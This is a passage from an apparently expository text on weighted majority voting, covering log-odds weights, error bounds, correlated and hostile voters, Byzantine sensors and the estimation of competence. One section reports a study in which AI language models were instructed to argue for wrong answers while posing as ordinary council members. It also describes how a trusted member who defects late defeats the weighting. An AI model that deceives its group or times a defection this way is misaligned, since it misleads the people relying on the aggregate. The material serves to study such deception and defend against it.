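A simple majority may still be nearly as accurate as a vote with the best weights. Grofman and colleagues report, from work that was unpublished at the time, that the best weights seem to add little in large groups. That is true if a simple majority is already almost certain to be right, but not if most voters are close to guessing at random. For example, adding 9,900 coin-flippers to 100 voters of competence 0.6 cuts the accuracy of a simple majority from about 98% to 58%, and log-odds weights would undo all of that harm.

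### The committee potential

Berend and Kontorovich measure how accurate a group can be with a single number, the *committee potential*:

Φ = sum of all the (p_i − ½) × ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

This Φ is different from the bell-curve function written with the same letter in earlier formulas. The number comes from counting each correct vote as a gain equal to the voter's weight and each wrong vote as a loss of the same size. The group is right if the total is positive. The total has an expected value of 2Φ and a standard deviation of at most 2√Φ, so as Φ grows, the expected lead of the correct option grows faster than the random variation around it.

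Berend and Kontorovich prove that the probability of a wrong decision under the best weights is

- at most e^(−Φ/2), and
- at least 3 / (4 × [1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ)]).

The error therefore approaches zero exactly when the potential grows without limit. Coin-flippers add nothing to the potential and take nothing away.

In the group of five, each strong voter contributes 0.4 × 2.197 = 0.879 to the potential and each weak voter 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.041, for a total of 1.88. A strong voter contributes about as much as 22 weak ones because her vote has 5.4 times the weight of a weak voter's and she is also right more often.

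The bounds place this group's error between 0.00007 and 0.39, a range too wide to be much use here. The true error is 0.073. Berend and Kontorovich show that neither bound can be improved in general using the potential alone. The upper bound is close to the true error for many equal voters who are slightly better than chance, and the lower bound is close for a single voter who is almost always right. When the potential Φ is small, there is a sharper lower bound, ½ × (1 − √Φ). Three voters of competence 0.6 have a potential of 0.12, so their error is at least 0.326. Their actual error is 0.352.

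Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, give tighter bounds that use each voter's competence separately. If both options are equally likely beforehand, the error is at most

½ × [product of all the 2 × √(p_i × (1 − p_i))]

The proof pairs each pattern of right and wrong votes with its mirror image, in which everyone who was right is wrong and everyone who was wrong is right. Both patterns split the voters into the same two camps, so the group can decide correctly in only one of them, and the log-odds rule does so in the likelier one. The total error is therefore half the sum, over all 2^n patterns, of the smaller probability in each pair. The smaller of two probabilities is at most the square root of their product. Here that square root is the same for every pair and equals the product of all the √(p_i × (1 − p_i)). Adding it up over all the patterns and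 halving the result gives the formula.

Each voter multiplies this upper bound by a factor, which is 1 if their competence is 0.5, 0.98 if it is 0.6 and 0.6 if it is 0.9. For the group of five, the upper bound is 0.169. Kontorovich and Avital's lower bound is the upper bound times e^(−s/2), where s is the square root of the sum of the voters' squared log-odds. For this group it is 0.034, so the true error of 0.073 now lies in a much narrower range.

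### Unequal prior odds and unequal costs

So far, both options have been equally likely before the vote and both kinds of mistake equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush show that dropping these assumptions leaves the voters' weights unchanged and only moves the point at which the group should switch from one option to the other. The group should choose X if

(weights for X) − (weights for Y) + ln(prior odds on X) + ln(stake in X / stake in Y)

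is positive. The stake in X is how much better it is to choose X than Y when X is correct, and the stake in Y is defined in the same way.

Prior odds work like an extra voter who always votes the same way. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain disease, and three doctors with competence 0.8 each give an independent opinion. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 9, which adds −2.197 to the total weight for disease. If two doctors say the patient has the disease and one disagrees, their net weight is 1.386, so the patient is probably healthy, with a 31% chance of disease. If all three say the patient has it, their weight is 4.159 and the chance is 88%.

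In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person may be worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is nine times as bad, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the total weight of the votes to convict must exceed that of the votes to acquit by ln 9, or about 2.197. Twelve jurors of competence 0.7 should then convict if at least eight vote to convict, while twelve jurors of competence 0.6 should require at least nine. Less competent jurors need a larger majority. Three jurors of competence 0.6 should never convict, because even a unanimous vote gives odds of guilt of only 3.4 to 1. Nitzan and Paroush point out that the decision-maker can do without the voters in such a case.

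Dietrich shows that a group can agree on the weights even if its members disagree about prior odds and costs. He derives the weights from a weaker principle: if the group chooses an option after one set of votes, it must also choose that option after any other set that makes it more likely to be correct. For independent voters, this principle implies log-odds weights and leaves only the threshold undetermined.

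Dietrich also covers voters who report how sure they are instead of just voting. If a person's reports are well calibrated, meaning that she is right 80% of the time when she says 80%, the group can use the log-odds of the reported probability as her weight without knowing her competence. Her weight can then differ from one question to the next. If the prior odds are unequal, every report already includes them, so the group has to subtract the extra copies to count them only once. The method works only if people can judge their own certainty and report it honestly.

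### Voters who recognise one option more easily

Some voters are right more often when one particular option is correct than when the other is, so their votes for the two options need different weights. Let p_X be the probability that a voter chooses X when X is correct, and p_Y the probability that she chooses Y when Y is correct. Dietrich's formulas give her vote for X a weight of ln(p_X / (1 − p_Y)) and her vote for Y a weight of ln(p_Y / (1 − p_X)).

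Weighting each vote by the evidence it provides fixes the problem in Cato's example, where rational voters are right 30% of the time when option L is correct and 90% of the time when R is. A vote for L has a weight of ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.099, and a vote for R has a weight of ln(0.9 / 0.7) = 0.251. Voters seldom choose L when R is correct, so a vote for L is much stronger evidence than a vote for R. The group should choose L whenever it gets more than about 19% of the votes.

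Kontorovich and Avital extend their upper bound to such voters by replacing competence with the average of p_X and p_Y, which is 0.6 here. For 100 of these voters, the error under the best weights is at most 6.5%, while a simple majority vote in a large group of them is wrong half the time.

### More than two options

A voter who is right 40% of the time on a multiple-choice question may still provide useful information. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) derive the best weights for questions with K options in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a study of how to combine the answers of several AI language models. *Optimal decision rules for fixed-size committees in polychotomous choice situations* (2001) had already extended the theory of committee decisions beyond two options.

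Ai and colleagues assume that each option is equally likely to be correct and that a voter who errs is equally likely to pick any of the K − 1 wrong options. A voter therefore chooses the correct option with probability p, and each wrong one with probability (1 − p) / (K − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which her vote raises the odds on an option against any other, so her weight is

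ln((K − 1) × p / (1 − p))

The group chooses the option with the largest total weight. With two options, the formula gives the usual log-odds. A voter's weight is zero at p = 1/K, the accuracy of a random guess among K options. A voter of competence 0.4 therefore has a negative weight with two options but a positive weight, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, with four.

The number of options also affects which voters the group should follow. Suppose one voter with competence 0.7 chooses one option and two voters with competence 0.4 both choose another. With four options, the better voter has a weight of 1.946 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.386, so the group should follow her. With ten options, she has 3.045 and they have 3.584, so the group should follow them. Two people who err independently seldom pick the same wrong answer when there are many to choose from, so their agreement is stronger evidence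 that they are right.

Ai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate than the weighted vote. They also prove that the weighted vote is more accurate than any individual voter, unless one voter's weight is at least as large as all the other weights combined. When voters are equally competent and better than chance, the option with the most votes is the best choice.

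The assumption about wrong answers is strong, since many questions have one especially tempting wrong option. Ai and colleagues randomly shuffle the option labels so that each voter's errors fall evenly across them. But several voters can still fall for the same tempting answer. Their errors are then not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

### When votes are not independent

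The derivation multiplies the effects of separate votes, which is correct only if the voters judge independently. Dietrich calls this independence assumption "quite radical". It requires that the evidence behind one person's vote not overlap with the evidence behind another's.

Suppose a voter with competence 0.8 and two with competence 0.7 use log-odds weights. The stronger voter's weight is 1.386 and the weaker two total 1.694, so any two voters outvote the third. If all three judge independently, the group is right 82.6% of the time. If one of the weaker voters secretly copies the other, the pair always outvotes the stronger voter, and the group's accuracy falls to 70%. That is worse than the best member alone, so the guarantee that weighted voting never does worse than her no longer holds. Because the pair contributes only one judgment, it should have a single weight of 0.847, which would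 let the stronger voter decide.

Partial copying calls for a partial discount. Grofman and colleagues consider a group of n people, all of competence p, who vote the same way, and each of whom follows an opinion leader with probability a. Independent votes would have a combined weight of n × ln(p / (1 − p)). The group should reduce this to about

ln(p / (1 − p)) + (n − 1) × ln([a + (1 − a) × p] / [a + (1 − a) × (1 − p)])

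Eleven voters of competence 0.6 have a combined weight of 4.46 if they vote independently. The combined weight falls to 3.09 if they follow the leader 20% of the time, to 1.74 if they follow 50% of the time, and to 0.41, the weight of one voter, if they always follow.

When votes depend on each other only within blocs, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating each bloc as one voter. The group finds the best rule for combining votes inside each bloc, works out how often that rule is right, and gives the bloc the corresponding log-odds weight. They expect the method to be close to the best possible even if the blocs are slightly correlated. It loses some information, because a bloc's single vote does not show whether its members were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split.

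Dependence can also make unequal weights better for equally competent voters. In Shapley and Grofman's example of nine voters in three districts, each district contains one member who is certain to be wrong and two honest ones. If the honest members are right 75% of the time, a voter picked at random has a competence of one half. A simple majority of all nine is right with probability 0.534. Giving weight only to the three voters in one district raises this to 0.562. Letting each district vote and going with the majority of districts raises it to 0.593, and no set of individual weights can reproduce that rule.

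Weighted voting falls short here because a given person's vote always adds the same amount. In these districts, what a vote means depends on how the others voted, since an option with two votes is probably right but a third vote makes it certainly wrong.

Dietrich proves that, if both options are equally likely beforehand and the two possible errors are equally serious, the group should choose the option under which the whole set of votes it received is more probable, even when votes depend on one another. But without independence, that probability is not a product of one factor per voter. Even if the probability of each pattern of right and wrong votes is the same whichever option is correct, a group of ten would have to know the probabilities of all 1,024 patterns, whereas ten competences are enough for independent voters.

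## Worse-than-random and hostile voters under weighted voting

A voter who is right less than half the time has negative log-odds. For example, the log-odds are −0.847 at a competence of 0.3 and 0.847 at a competence of 0.7. Adding a negative weight to one side has the same effect as adding an equal positive weight to the other, so the most accurate rule, which weights votes by the voters' log-odds, counts this voter's vote for the opposite side.

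Suppose that three voters of competence 0.7 and two of competence 0.3 vote independently. A simple majority of the five is right with probability 0.585. Ignoring the two weak voters raises this to 0.784. Reversing their votes raises it further, to 0.837, because the group then has in effect five voters of competence 0.7.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) allows any competence between 0 and 1. Voters equally far above and below 0.5 contribute equally to its committee potential. A voter of competence 0.3 contributes (0.3 − 0.5) × (−0.847) = 0.169, the same as a voter of competence 0.7, and only a voter of competence 0.5 contributes nothing.

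### Knowing which way to count a vote

Papers on weighted voting often assume that every voter's competence is at least one half and add that this loses no generality, because a group can reverse the vote of a voter with competence p to get a vote with competence 1 − p. This is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the group knows which voters are below one half.

Reversing votes by mistake lowers accuracy more than reversing them correctly raises it. Suppose the group is unsure whether the two doubtful members both have competence 0.3 or both have 0.7. Ignoring them gives an accuracy of 0.784. Reversing their votes raises this to 0.837 if their competence is 0.3, but lowers it to 0.585 if their competence is 0.7. Reversing is better than ignoring them only if the group is at least 79% sure that their competence is 0.3.

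A voter can also be wrong most of the time in some cases without deserving a negative weight. Cato's rational voters are right 30% of the time when option L is correct and 90% of the time when R is. A group that tested them only on questions where L was correct would measure a competence of 0.3 and reverse their votes. But a vote for L is three times as likely when L is correct as when R is, so it is evidence for L. After the reversal, a large group would almost always choose L, whichever option was correct.

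### A hostile voter who knows the rule

Under equal weights, a hostile voter who knows the answers does the most harm by always voting for the wrong option. Under log-odds weights, the same policy makes her the group's most useful voter, because once the group has seen that she is always wrong, it can reverse her vote and be right every time.

Suppose a hostile voter joins three honest voters of competence 0.7 and knows the answer to every question. She follows a steady policy, voting correctly with the same probability on each question. The group learns this probability from her record and sets her weight to match.

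| Chance that she votes correctly | Her log-odds weight | Accuracy with equal weights | Accuracy with log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | 0.564 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.197 | 0.595 | 0.910 |
| 0.2 | −1.386 | 0.627 | 0.847 |
| 0.3 | −0.847 | 0.658 | 0.784 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.721 | 0.784 |

The hostile voter's most harmful steady policy is to toss a coin. The group then gives her no weight and decides as if she were absent, so she harms it only by withholding what she knows. In this small group, voting correctly with any probability between 0.3 and 0.7 would serve her equally well, because her weight would be too small to overturn a two-to-one decision. If a fourth honest voter of competence 0.7 joined, the honest votes could tie, and any policy except a coin toss would help the group.

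A bloc can do more damage than this, because weights fitted to each voter separately do not account for who votes together. Suppose ten hostile voters always vote alike and are right 56.5% of the time. Each has a weight of 0.26, so their total is 2.61, slightly more than the three honest voters' 2.54. The bloc therefore decides every question, and the group's accuracy falls from 0.784 to 0.565. Equal weights would be even worse, because the ten could then vote for the wrong option every time and still win.

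### Dishonest sensors

Engineers have studied the same problem of hostile voters in distributed detection, where many sensors each judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether somebody is using a radio frequency, and report to a fusion centre that combines the answers. They call the log-odds rule the Chair–Varshney rule, after a 1986 paper, and call sensors that send false reports "Byzantine".

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that the centre can use this rule against dishonest sensors only if it knows which ones they are and how often they reverse their readings. Because the centre rarely has this information, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game. The dishonest sensors choose how often to reverse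 their readings, the centre guesses how often, and neither sees the other's choice.

In the simulations, 20 sensors each read the state correctly 90% of the time. The centre receives reports on several states at once, so it can compare each sensor's reports with the rest. It knows how many sensors are dishonest but not which ones. It guesses how the dishonest sensors behave, then chooses the most likely combination of states, averaging over every possible set of dishonest sensors.

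| Dishonest sensors out of 20 | States judged together | Most harmful policy | Centre's error rate | Error rate of a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | Reverse half of the readings | 0.0004 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 4 | Usually reverse all, sometimes half | 0.004 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 4 | Reverse all | 0.055 | 0.279 |
| 6 | 10 | Reverse half | 0.0001 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 10 | Usually reverse half, sometimes all | 0.0004 | 0.126 |
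| 9 | 10 | Reverse half or all, equally often | 0.0016 | 0.279 |

A sensor that reverses half of its readings is in effect reporting at random. This is the saboteurs' best policy when the centre can identify them easily, either because there are few of them or because it sees many reports from each. With six dishonest sensors and four states, the centre's error rate is 0.0004 if they report at random, but would be about 0.000005 if they reversed every reading. When the saboteurs are numerous and the reports few, the centre can't identify them reliably, and reversing every reading is the better attack.

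The centre does much worse if it knows only the chance that a sensor is dishonest. If that chance is 30% for each sensor, dishonest sensors do the most damage by always reversing their reports, whether the centre judges 4 or 10 states. With four states, the centre's error rate is then 0.035, compared with 0.073 for a simple majority. Sometimes more than half of the sensors are dishonest, and the centre then mistakes them for the honest ones.

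*Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) shows that if the centre can't tell the sensors apart, their reports carry no information once saboteurs who reverse a proportion f of their readings make up 1 / (2f) of all sensors. For saboteurs who reverse every reading, this share is one half, which is also the break-even share for hostile voters who know no more than the honest ones. For saboteurs who reverse 80% of their readings, it is 62.5%. Saboteurs who reverse half their readings at random would have to make up the whole network.

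### Turning after gaining trust

A hostile voter can do more damage by changing how she votes than by following a steady policy, because the group sets her weight from her past votes. She can vote honestly until the group trusts her and then vote for the wrong answer.

Suppose a hostile voter has been right 95% of the time and the other three members have competence 0.7. Her weight is 2.94 and theirs add up to 2.54, so the group follows her even when all three oppose her. Its accuracy is therefore 0 on the questions where she deliberately votes wrong. With equal weights it would be about 0.56, because the honest voters would outvote her when all three are right and win half of the ties that occur when exactly two are right.

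A hostile voter can do harm without suddenly changing her behaviour. If she knows every answer and votes wrongly on one question in twenty, her competence is 0.95 and her weight correctly reflects it. The group is right 95% of the time with her and only 78.4% without her, but she chooses which 5% it gets wrong. If each of those questions matters more than about five times as much as each of the others, the group would be better off without her.

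### Caps, zero weights and re-estimation

One defence is to cap the weights so that no member can outvote all the others, however good her record. In the group of four, under any cap between 0.85 and 2.54, the trusted voter decides unless the other three all oppose her.

| Treatment of the trusted voter | Accuracy while she is right 95% of the time | Accuracy on questions she attacks |
|---|---|---|
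| Full weight of 2.94 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Weight capped between 0.85 and 2.54 | 0.942 | 0.343 |
| Same weight as the others | 0.863 | 0.564 |
| No weight | 0.784 | 0.784 |

The cap lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point while she is loyal, and it raises accuracy if she attacks more than about 2.4% of the questions. At that rate her true competence is 0.927 instead of 0.95, and its log-odds equal the combined weight of the other three. If she attacks more than about 26% of the questions, her true competence is below 0.7, and the group should give her no weight. A cap is therefore useful when a group suspects that a voter's true competence is lower than her past accuracy. It lowers accuracy more in a group whose best member really is far better than the others. If she were right 99.9% of the time and never attacked, capping her weight at 2.54 or less would cut the group's accuracy from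 0.999 to about 0.972.

Another defence is to give worse-than-random voters a weight of zero instead of a negative one. In the group of five at the start, this lowers accuracy from 0.837 to 0.784, but it prevents hostile voters from exploiting the reversal of their votes. Under negative weights, a hostile voter could build up a record of being right 5% of the time and then start voting correctly. The group would reverse her votes and be wrong on every question she chose. Zero weights also limit the damage when the group mistakes a good voter for a bad one. They don't protect against a voter who earns a high positive weight and then starts voting wrongly.

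A group that learns the correct answers afterwards can also keep updating the weights. Suppose the trusted voter has been right on 95 of 100 questions and then votes wrongly every time. After three wrong votes, the other three voters can overrule her if they are unanimous. But it takes 36 wrong votes before her weight falls below 0.847 and a two-to-one majority of the others can defeat her. If the group counts only the last 20 questions, and she had 19 of those right before she began voting wrongly, a two-to-one majority can defeat her after six wrong votes. However, 20 questions give a noisy estimate of competence. A loyal voter of competence 0.7 will typically score between 60% and 80%, so the group will often give honest members the wrong weights.

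### Councils of language models

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, tested signed weights on groups of three AI language models, some of which they had instructed to mislead the others. The models answered a question separately and then discussed it for two rounds, where each could propose an answer, challenge another member or concede. The main test used 1,500 true-or-false claims, each run three times. A misleading model knew the correct answer but was instructed to argue for the most defensible wrong one while behaving like an ordinary member. Its first proposed answer was wrong in 87% to 100% of cases.

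The method estimates each member's reliability from questions with known answers, and about 25 questions were enough. The fitted reliabilities were 0.18 to 0.24 for misleading members and 0.55 to 0.66 for genuine ones. The members at 0.55 were each the only genuine member alongside two misleading ones, whose arguments sometimes persuaded them.

The table compares four ways of combining the answers. The third gives each member one signed weight. The fourth learns how each member votes when each option is correct, so its weights can differ between options, as they must for Cato's voters.

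| Questions and misleading members | Simple majority | Members below chance ignored | One signed weight per member | Signed weights that depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, none | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| True or false, one of three | 0.573 | 0.751 | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| True or false, two of three | 0.369 | 0.661 | 0.734 | 0.892 |
| Medical, three options, two of three | 0.209 | 0.570 | 0.471 | 0.840 |
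| General knowledge, four options, two of three | 0.433 | 0.683 | 0.698 | 0.721 |

With two misleading members, a simple majority was right on about 37% of the true-or-false claims, while single signed weights kept accuracy at the level of a majority vote of honest models. The richer weights did better than any honest council. But on the medical questions, single signed weights did worse than ignoring the bad members. A logistic regression trained on the members' votes was slightly more accurate than all of these on the general-knowledge questions, at 0.743.

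In one of their worked examples, two misleading members, with fitted reliabilities of 0.21 and 0.29, argued that a true claim was false. The third member, with a reliability of 0.60, first said it was true, gave in to them, and then changed back. A simple majority vote gave "false". The signed vote gave "true" with a probability of 0.89, and two thirds of the evidence for that answer came from the reversed votes.

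These gains depend on the saboteurs not adapting. The misleading models had the right answer and argued against it on nearly every question, so a council that had learned to reverse their votes could infer the answer from them. Stan and Napoletano also ran a simulation in which two members gave a wrong answer in a chosen proportion of cases. With a single signed weight per member, accuracy fell from 0.751 to 0.684 when that proportion was 40%, and rose to 0.915 when it was 100%. At 40%, a member who is normally right about 70% of the time becomes close to a coin-flipper, which in theory is the most harmful fixed policy. Stan and Napoletano leave saboteurs who adapt to the weighting rule as an open problem.

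They did measure two other limits of the method:

- If different members misbehave on each question, no individual record shows who is unreliable. When two randomly chosen members gave wrong answers 40% of the time, the signed vote was right on 55.7% of claims and the simple majority on 56.2%.
- If two members behave well while the council learns the weights and mislead it afterwards, the signed vote is right only about 17% of the time, less than half as often as the simple majority at 37%. Accuracy recovers to 45% if the misbehaviour covers the last fifth of the data used to learn the weights, and to 72% if it covers all of it.

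The method keeps each fitted competence between 0.05 and 0.95, which caps the weight of a single vote at 2.94. This cap is too loose to protect a small group, because the late defector had that weight and overruled three colleagues of competence 0.7.

Discussion also made weighted voting less accurate. With two misleading members, a single signed weight per member gave an accuracy of 0.93 on the true-or-false claims when it used only the answers given before the discussion, and 0.73 when it used the whole exchange. The misleading members' arguments changed the genuine member's mind, and no weight on the misleading members' own votes can correct for that.

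### Objections to reversing or discounting people's votes

People accept a fusion centre reversing a faulty sensor, but they may object to reversing a person's vote, because that counts it for the option she opposed. Romaniega Sancho expects voters to reject negative weights. He also doubts that many would reverse their own votes voluntarily, since people tend to overestimate how often they are right, and even someone who admits she is right less than half the time can find other reasons for her choice.

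A weight of zero avoids the reversal but excludes the voter from the decision. Romaniega Sancho discusses an objection from the philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* that excluding people can express disrespect, whatever its effect on accuracy. The objection is much stronger for a national election than for a panel of radiologists, because citizens have a claim to a say in the laws that bind them, while a radiologist has no comparable claim to influence a stranger's diagnosis.

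It is also hard to decide who should judge competence, and how. The group can check a forecaster's record, but many political questions never get an agreed answer, so weights for those questions would have to come from a test. Romaniega Sancho warns that intelligence is a poor guide. In an experiment he describes, people drew conclusions from a table of figures. When the figures were about a skin treatment, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures were about a gun ban, answers split along party lines, and the split was wider among those who were good with numbers. A later replication confirmed that people reason in favour of their own side, but found less clear evidence that skill with numbers makes this worse. Romaniega Sancho suggests testing people's habits of rational thinking and the knowledge that the decision requires.

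Even a good test of rationality would not always pick out better voters. In Cato's example, a large panel of perfectly rational experts is right no more often than an electorate of people who guess at random, and the guessers do better whenever L is correct. Whoever designs the test also gains power over the result, and would be tempted to include questions that favor their own side.

Weights also give voters a reason to vote insincerely. Suppose the two members of competence 0.3 find out that the group reverses their votes. If they want their opinions to count, they will vote for the options they believe are wrong. Reversing these votes restores their original opinions, and the group's accuracy falls from 0.837 to 0.585, the same as with equal weights. If the group updates the weights, it finds that their votes are now right 70% of the time and makes their weights positive, which gives them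 a reason to vote sincerely again. Reversal therefore works reliably only on voters who don't know about it or don't react to it. Positive weights also tempt voters to build a good record by copying a respected colleague, which makes the group count the same judgment twice.

Romaniega Sancho's reply to the charge of disrespect is to guarantee every voter a weight of at least 1 and give more competent voters extra. A voter's weight is

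1 + (W − 1) × p^k

plus a random error that stands for imperfect measurement, where W is the largest possible weight and k controls how steeply the weight rises with competence. He proves that if voters above one half have any chance of appearing in the electorate, a suitable k, a large enough W and small enough errors make the accuracy of a growing electorate approach 1. This holds with probability one, even if average competence is well below one half.

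For example, take 100 voters, of whom 10 have competence 0.9 and 90 have competence 0.4. A simple majority is right about 15% of the time. If competence is measured without error, setting W = 10 and k = 2 gives each strong voter a weight of 8.29 and each weak one 2.44, which raises accuracy to about 79%. With 1,000 voters in the same proportions, a simple majority is right less than 0.1% of the time and the weighted vote about 99.5% of the time. With a steepness of k = 1, no value of W would make the weighted vote favor the right answer on average, because a strong voter would need more than 2.25 times the weight of a weak one, and the formula always gives less than that.

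The guarantee lowers accuracy in smaller groups. If the 100 voters followed only their 10 strong members, they would be right 99.9% of the time instead of 79%. The guarantee also meets only part of the objection, because although nobody loses her vote, some people's votes still count more than three times as much as others'. Romaniega Sancho replies that many existing procedures weight votes unequally, though usually for reasons other than competence. Someone who believes that political equality requires equal votes will object to those procedures too.

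With a minimum weight, the group never reverses or ignores a hostile voter's vote, so always voting for the wrong option is again her most harmful steady policy. With W = 10 and k = 2, however, this policy leaves her with the minimum weight of 1, while an honest voter of competence 0.9 has a weight of 8.29. In a large group of such voters, the always-wrong voters would have to make up about 87% to cancel out the honest ones, compared with 44% under equal weights.

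## Estimating the weights, and what happens when they are wrong

Log-odds weights require each voter's competence, which a group can only estimate. The obvious method is to score each voter on past questions and put the share of correct answers into the log-odds formula. The resulting weights can be badly wrong when records are short. A coin-flipper gets five out of five right about 3% of the time, and the formula then gives her an infinite weight. In a group of 20 coin-flippers, the chance that at least one gets all five right is 47%.

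### Weights from a scored record

Berend and Kontorovich study three ways to turn a record of k correct answers out of m into a weight:

- The *plug-in weight* is the log-odds of the score, ln(k / (m − k)).
- The *cautious weight* is the score minus one half, k/m − ½. Near one half, log-odds are about four times this number, so the two kinds of weight lead to similar decisions among voters of middling competence.
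- The *Bayesian weight* is ln((α + k) / (β + m − k)), where α and β describe what the group believed about its voters beforehand. Setting both to 1 means that every competence from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. It has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer to each record.

| Record | Plug-in weight | Cautious weight | Bayesian weight (α = β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 0.50 | 1.79 |
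| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 95 of 100 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 2.77 |

The cautious weight ignores the length of the record, so a record of five correct votes out of five gets a larger weight than 95 out of 100. The weight never exceeds one half, which limits the damage from a lucky record but also prevents full use of an outstanding voter. Four voters of competence 0.65 have a combined cautious weight of 0.60, so they outvote a voter of competence 0.99, whose weight is 0.49, even though she is right in 89% of the cases where all four disagree with her.

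Berend and Kontorovich prove that the cautious weight works in large groups even if each voter has answered only one scored question. The probability of a wrong decision is at most

e^(−(8/n) × S²)

where S is the sum of all the (p_i − ½)². With 500 voters of competence 0.7 this is below 0.2%. With competence 0.6, the same guarantee takes 8,000 voters.

The plug-in weight needs long records. Its guarantee depends on the number of scored answers times the smaller of p and 1 − p, because a very good voter's record is informative only once it includes some of her rare wrong answers, and a very bad voter's only once it includes some of her rare right ones. The guarantee is weak in small groups. For two voters at 0.9 and three at 0.6, one choice of its settings requires about 17,000 scored answers from each voter and guarantees only an error below 0.71, while the true error with the best weights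 is 0.073.

A second guarantee uses only what the group can observe. The group adopts the plug-in weights only if they imply a small enough error. The probability that it adopts them and then decides wrongly is at most the sum of all the 1/√m_i, where m_i is the number of answers in voter i's record. With five voters, this bound falls to 5% when each has a record of 10,000 answers.

If the prior beliefs are correct, the Bayesian weight is the most accurate weight that can be estimated from any given record, but Berend and Kontorovich could not work out how often decisions made with it are wrong.

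They also simulated groups of five, with 100,000 trials for each setting. In one test, they chose competences for which the cautious formula loses the most accuracy even when the group knows those competences exactly. With very short records, the Bayesian weight did best and the plug-in weight worst, but from about 13 scored answers per voter the plug-in weight beat both others. In another test, each voter's competence was drawn at random between 0 and 1. The Bayesian weight then did best throughout, as expected, and the plug-in weight needed about 60 answers per voter to overtake the cautious one.

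### Scoring voters without an answer key

Often nobody ever learns the correct answers. A group can still compare each voter with the others.

Suppose a voter has competence p, and the majority of the other voters, whose errors are independent of hers, is right with probability P. She agrees with that majority when both are right or both are wrong, so her agreement rate is

r = p × P + (1 − p) × (1 − P)

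Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

r − ½ = 2 × (p − ½) × (P − ½)

If the probability P that the majority is right is 0.9, a voter of competence 0.7 agrees with the majority 66% of the time and a voter of competence 0.3 agrees 34% of the time. If P is 0.1, these figures are swapped. Agreement therefore ranks voters correctly when P is above one half and in reverse order when P is below it. If P is exactly one half, every voter agrees with the majority half the time, so agreement cannot be used to rank them.

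Grofman and colleagues report a version of this result by Scott Feld under the heading "Correcting a True-False Exam Without an Answer Key". They use r − ½ directly as the weight. For competences between 0.55 and 0.76, log-odds are close to a fixed multiple of p − ½, so these weights are nearly optimal, but they are too small for a voter of competence 0.9.

Feld's version compares a voter with the majority of a group that includes her, which makes weak voters in small groups look better than they are. In a group with two voters of competence 0.7, a voter who flips a coin agrees with the majority of all three 71% of the time, because her own vote helps make that majority. If her vote is excluded and a coin settles ties between the other two, she agrees with the result exactly half the time.

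Sevüktekin and Singer (2023), in *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation*, leave out each voter's own vote when measuring agreement. They prove that if a group has at least three members, all better than chance, agreement rates rank the voters correctly, and each rate lies between one half and that voter's true competence. If some members are worse than chance, the ranking is still correct in a large enough group, provided that the accuracy of a simple majority approaches 1 as the group grows. In this case, the estimates for both good and bad voters move towards one half.

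This shrinkage may do no harm. In the group of two voters at 0.9 and three at 0.6, a strong voter agrees with the majority of the others 70.5% of the time and a weak one 57.1% of the time. The log-odds of these rates are 0.87 and 0.29, far below the true weights of 2.20 and 0.41. But two strong voters still outweigh three weak ones, so the group makes the same decisions as it would with the best weights and is right 92.7% of the time.

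### What three voters reveal about one another

Pairs of voters can replace the majority as a standard of comparison. Let x_i = 2p_i − 1, which runs from −1 for a voter who is always wrong to 1 for one who is always right. If voters i and j agree with probability a_ij, the formula for agreement with a majority becomes

2 × a_ij − 1 = x_i × x_j

Three voters give three such equations, which are enough to find three unknowns. Writing c_ij for 2 × a_ij − 1,

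x_1² = c_12 × c_13 / c_23

Suppose that voters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, voters 1 and 3 on 58%, and voters 2 and 3 on 56%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, and x_1² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. So x_1 is either 0.8, which gives competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, or −0.8, which gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

Asking more questions without known answers cannot decide between the two solutions. If the two options are equally likely to be correct, voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 produce every pattern of votes exactly as often as voters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The group has to add an assumption, for example that most of its members are better than chance, or use a few questions with known answers. With the best weights, this trio's decision depends only on the first voter, who is right either 90% or 10% of the time. One question with a known answer therefore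 gives odds of 9 to 1 between the two solutions, and two that favor the same solution give 81 to 1.

The method also fails if voter 3 guesses at random, because c_13 and c_23 are then both zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Even if voter 3 has a competence of 0.6, the estimates are unreliable in practice. After 100 questions, the estimate of c_23 has a standard error of about 0.1, almost as large as its true value of 0.12.

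### Using the whole record of votes

With more voters, a group can combine many comparisons. The oldest method for doing so, as Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It alternates between two steps:

1. Guess the answers, usually by simple majority, and score every voter against the guesses.
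2. Use the scores as weights to make better guesses, then return to the first step, until nothing changes.

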